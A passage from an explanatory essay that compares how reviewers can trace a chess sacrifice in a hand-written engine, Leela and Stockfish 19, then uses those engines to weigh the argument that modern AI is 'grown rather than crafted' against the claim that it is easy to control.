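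A reviewer can look up the evaluation terms at the end of the hand-written engine's expected line. Suppose that, after a sacrifice by White, king safety is worth +2.6 and material −2, for a total of +0.6, while White's best quiet move scores +0.3 with no contribution from king safety. If king safety explains the sacrifice, the engine should stop sacrificing when its king-safety weights are cut by more than about 11.5%, because 2.6 × 0.885 − 2 is about 0.3. To check this, the reviewer has to rerun the whole search, since the new weights may also change which line the engine expects. If the engine still sacrifices after a much larger cut, king safety was not the main reason.

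Leela has no such term to change. A reviewer can check whether the policy output ranked the bishop move highest from the beginning or whether the move rose to the top during the search. Comparing the value outputs after the sacrifice and after the quiet move shows how highly the network rated each position. To look for a cause inside the network, the reviewer could switch off a feature connected with the black king and see whether the sacrifice becomes less likely. The reviewer could also search Leela's training games for similar sacrifices. Finding many would make it plausible that Leela learned the idea from them, but proving it would require training another network without them.

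One useful check on Stockfish 19 is to have Leela score the position at the end of Stockfish's expected line. If both scores are high, Stockfish probably learned its judgement from Leela, though both scores could also be high because the attack is good. Removing White's queen or one of Black's defenders from that position and rescoring it would show which pieces the score depends on.

Stockfish's public history allows another check, as long as the reviewer runs the engine on a single thread with fixed settings. If Stockfish 18 plays the quiet move and Stockfish 19 sacrifices, the reviewer can test a version halfway between them and keep halving the interval. With 200 relevant changes, finding one that switches the choice takes at most eight runs. The developers' notes give the purpose of that change and the results of its test games. But a change that only alters the order of the search can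 also switch a close decision, so the reviewer should test several similar positions before treating the change as the reason for the sacrifice.

Someone can answer for the design of each engine. The programmer who wrote the king-safety term can defend its value, Leela's developers can defend their objective and choice of games, and Stockfish's maintainers can show which tests a change passed. These answers differ in how directly they explain what the engine did with this bishop. Only the hand-written engine lets a reviewer test a chess explanation by changing a named quantity, and even that explanation may fail when the search runs again.

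### Grown or crafted

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the same institute, argue that people grow modern AI systems rather than craft them. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers, but not how the resulting numbers produce its behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these engineers to a biologist who can read an animal's DNA but cannot tell from it how the animal will act.

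Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had already made an opposing case in *AI is easy to control* (2023), arguing that a neural network is much easier to control than a brain because developers can read and change all its numbers and choose all its training data. Samuel might have added that a grown system still depends on its maker's choices, since somebody chooses the objective and decides when to stop training.

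The evidence from engines supports parts of both positions. Being able to change a network is useful, but developers also need to know what to change. Researchers corrected many of Leela's errors by changing its activations, which nobody could do to a grandmaster. Developers had access to every number in KataGo's network, but this did not show them its trouble with rings.

"Crafted" does not perfectly describe older engines either, since Deep Blue's builders had to run the search rules they had written to learn what those rules would do. Stockfish 19 combines both approaches by using a trained network inside a search written by people. The difference between crafted and trained engines is clearest when something goes wrong. Once Deep Blue's team had traced its time-control bug, Hoane could repair the code. KataGo's developers learned which positions caused its fault and added some to its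 training, but they could not repair it in the same way.

Chess makes several of these problems look easier than they are elsewhere. Its rules are fixed and complete, so AlphaZero could practise on exactly the game it would later play. A chatbot or a hiring program has to deal with people and situations that its developers never simulated. Chess games also have undisputed results, so Fishtest can compare two versions of Stockfish over 100,000 games. No such test can establish whether a program gives good medical advice, because doctors may disagree about the answer and the consequences may take years to appear.

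Chess also avoids Wiener's main danger almost entirely because its score is clear. Winning on points cannot go against a chess player's real interests when points are all the player wants. Small exceptions occur even in games. KataGo, for example, passed too early because the computer rules counted territory differently from the way people usually do. Outside games, much of the difficulty is deciding what should count as winning.

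Yudkowsky's confidence in Kasparov assumed that Kasparov's goal was known. A chess engine's goal is stated in the rules of chess, and anyone can see whether the engine reaches it. Observers may be unsure what a system is aiming at if it learned from human writing and people's ratings of its answers. Seeing it perform its tasks well makes them more confident in its ability, but doesn't show them its goal.
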